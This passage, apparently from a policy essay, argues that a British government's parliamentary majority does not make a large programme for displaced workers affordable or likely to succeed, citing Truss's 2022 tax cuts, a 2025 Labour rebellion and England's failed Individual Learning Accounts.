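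A parliamentary majority does not make a programme affordable. British output is about £3 trillion a year, so a programme on the scale of the Marshall Plan, at 1.2 per cent of output, would cost £36 billion a year. In September 2022 Liz Truss's government announced £45 billion of tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Interest rates on government debt jumped despite her party's large majority, and she resigned the next month.

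A prime minister also cannot always rely on a parliamentary majority. In the summer of 2025 more than 120 Labour MPs opposed cuts to disability benefits, and Starmer abandoned most of the savings. MPs would probably rebel less over help for displaced workers than over cuts, but they might well rebel over the taxes or cuts needed to fund it.

With an invented 80 per cent chance of success at each of the six tasks, a programme had a 26 per cent chance overall. If the votes are certain, as assumed here for a British government with a majority, and the other five chances stay the same, this rises to only 33 per cent. If the chance of winning the votes in Congress is 10 per cent, the American figure is about 3 per cent, a tenth of the British one. On these assumptions, a parliamentary majority is a great advantage over a divided American government, but a programme with the votes would still fail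 about two times in three.

England's Individual Learning Accounts failed in this way. Tony Blair's government, which had a very large majority, introduced them in 2000 to help adults pay for training. People opened more than two million accounts, but the government did little to check the companies providing the courses, and some claimed money for training that never took place. Ministers closed the scheme in November 2001, after little more than a year. It had cost about £290 million, and auditors estimated fraud and abuse might account for nearly £100 million of that.
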